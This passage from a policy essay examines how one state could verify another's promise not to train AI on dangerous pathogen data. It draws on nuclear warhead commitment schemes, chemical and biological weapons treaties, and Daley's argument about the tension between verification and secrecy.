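Training files are therefore harder to find, but once A has committed to them, they are easier to identify exactly. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes using commitments for warheads too. Each side would publish a new commitment whenever a warhead moved or changed status, with a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeyed the treaty. The other side could later ask to see selected records. The system combines American and Russian hash functions so that it doesn't rely on one country's cryptography, and it remains secure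 as long as either function does. A and B could combine American and Chinese hash functions in the same way.

Perry's system depends on accurate national inventories. Both governments have strong reasons to keep these for their own use, since a false record could cause them to lose track of a weapon. A's developer also needs reliable records to run and repair a large training job, so keeping a second, false set would take effort. Records created during training are therefore better evidence than a summary written for inspectors, but a determined government could still prepare both a true set and a false one.

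The warhead test also addresses an easier problem than verifying A's promise. It shows that an object is what its owner says it is, just as an inclusion rule requires a developer to show that an agreed safety dataset is present. It doesn't show that the owner has no other warheads. To verify A's promise, B must establish that a forbidden file is absent, and B has no single reference that covers every possible rewording of that file.

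In some respects, biology is a closer match to AI training data than missiles are. The same measurement of how a virus evades immunity could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon, and the laboratories that produce such data do mostly lawful work. But while the Biological Weapons Convention allows dangerous agents in types and quantities justified by peaceful purposes, a promise by A based on Biosecurity Data Levels would ban files because of their contents, so B would not have to judge why A's developer wanted them.

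Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures have needed little change since 1997, while AI capabilities change over 6 to 24 months. They add that AI inspections would be harder to staff, because inspectors at the OPCW and IAEA earn about $80,000–130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 or more.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organization, objects more broadly that treating AI as a class of weapons is a "category error", because arms control was built to count and limit weapons and AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a strong objection to copying a missile treaty, but a weaker one to a narrow rule on pathogen data, which would not affect most AI development.

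### Whether better checks expose more secrets

Daley argues that improving verification can make an agreement harder to reach. His example is a US–China agreement to declare and monitor training runs above a certain size. To check compliance, each side would need information about the other's chips, networks and workloads. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing capacity is, especially if the other side combined them with satellite images and hiring records. The other side could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI.

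If A feared this, it would disclose less, and B would have more doubt. B's domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more access, which would increase A's fear of espionage. Better analysis could therefore help B detect cheating but also make A less likely to agree to monitoring.

Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other information, and to let the inspected state check what they collect, keep and disclose. He calls this "filterability" and considers it unproven for large-scale monitoring against a hostile state. Zero-knowledge methods can limit what a particular check reveals, but they don't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept or prevent its intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

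The best reply is that governments can design checks that protect the secret, and that this has made agreements possible before. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options that led to the INF Treaty. Its proposals assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may cover that work. They combine specialised monitoring hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked and that runs agreed tests on private data. According to the report, rules on data-centre computing can't be verified yet.

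The CargoScan settlement supports this reply, because the two sides reduced Soviet concerns without giving up the agreed check. For training data, a fixed yes-or-no question would leak far less than the continuous monitoring in Daley's example. The reply is weaker when B has to search for undeclared training. B can't know which buildings or computers matter, so it is likely to ask for broader access and see more information unrelated to the agreement.

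Daley suggests that states aim to catch consequential cheating early enough to respond, instead of trying to prove that none has occurred. For A and B, that could mean agreeing on how much BDL-4 data B must be able to detect, and with what probability. They might find those figures as hard to settle as the choice between three inspections and seven.

Daley also recommends joint technical tests before either side commits to a negotiating position. The tests would show what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises.
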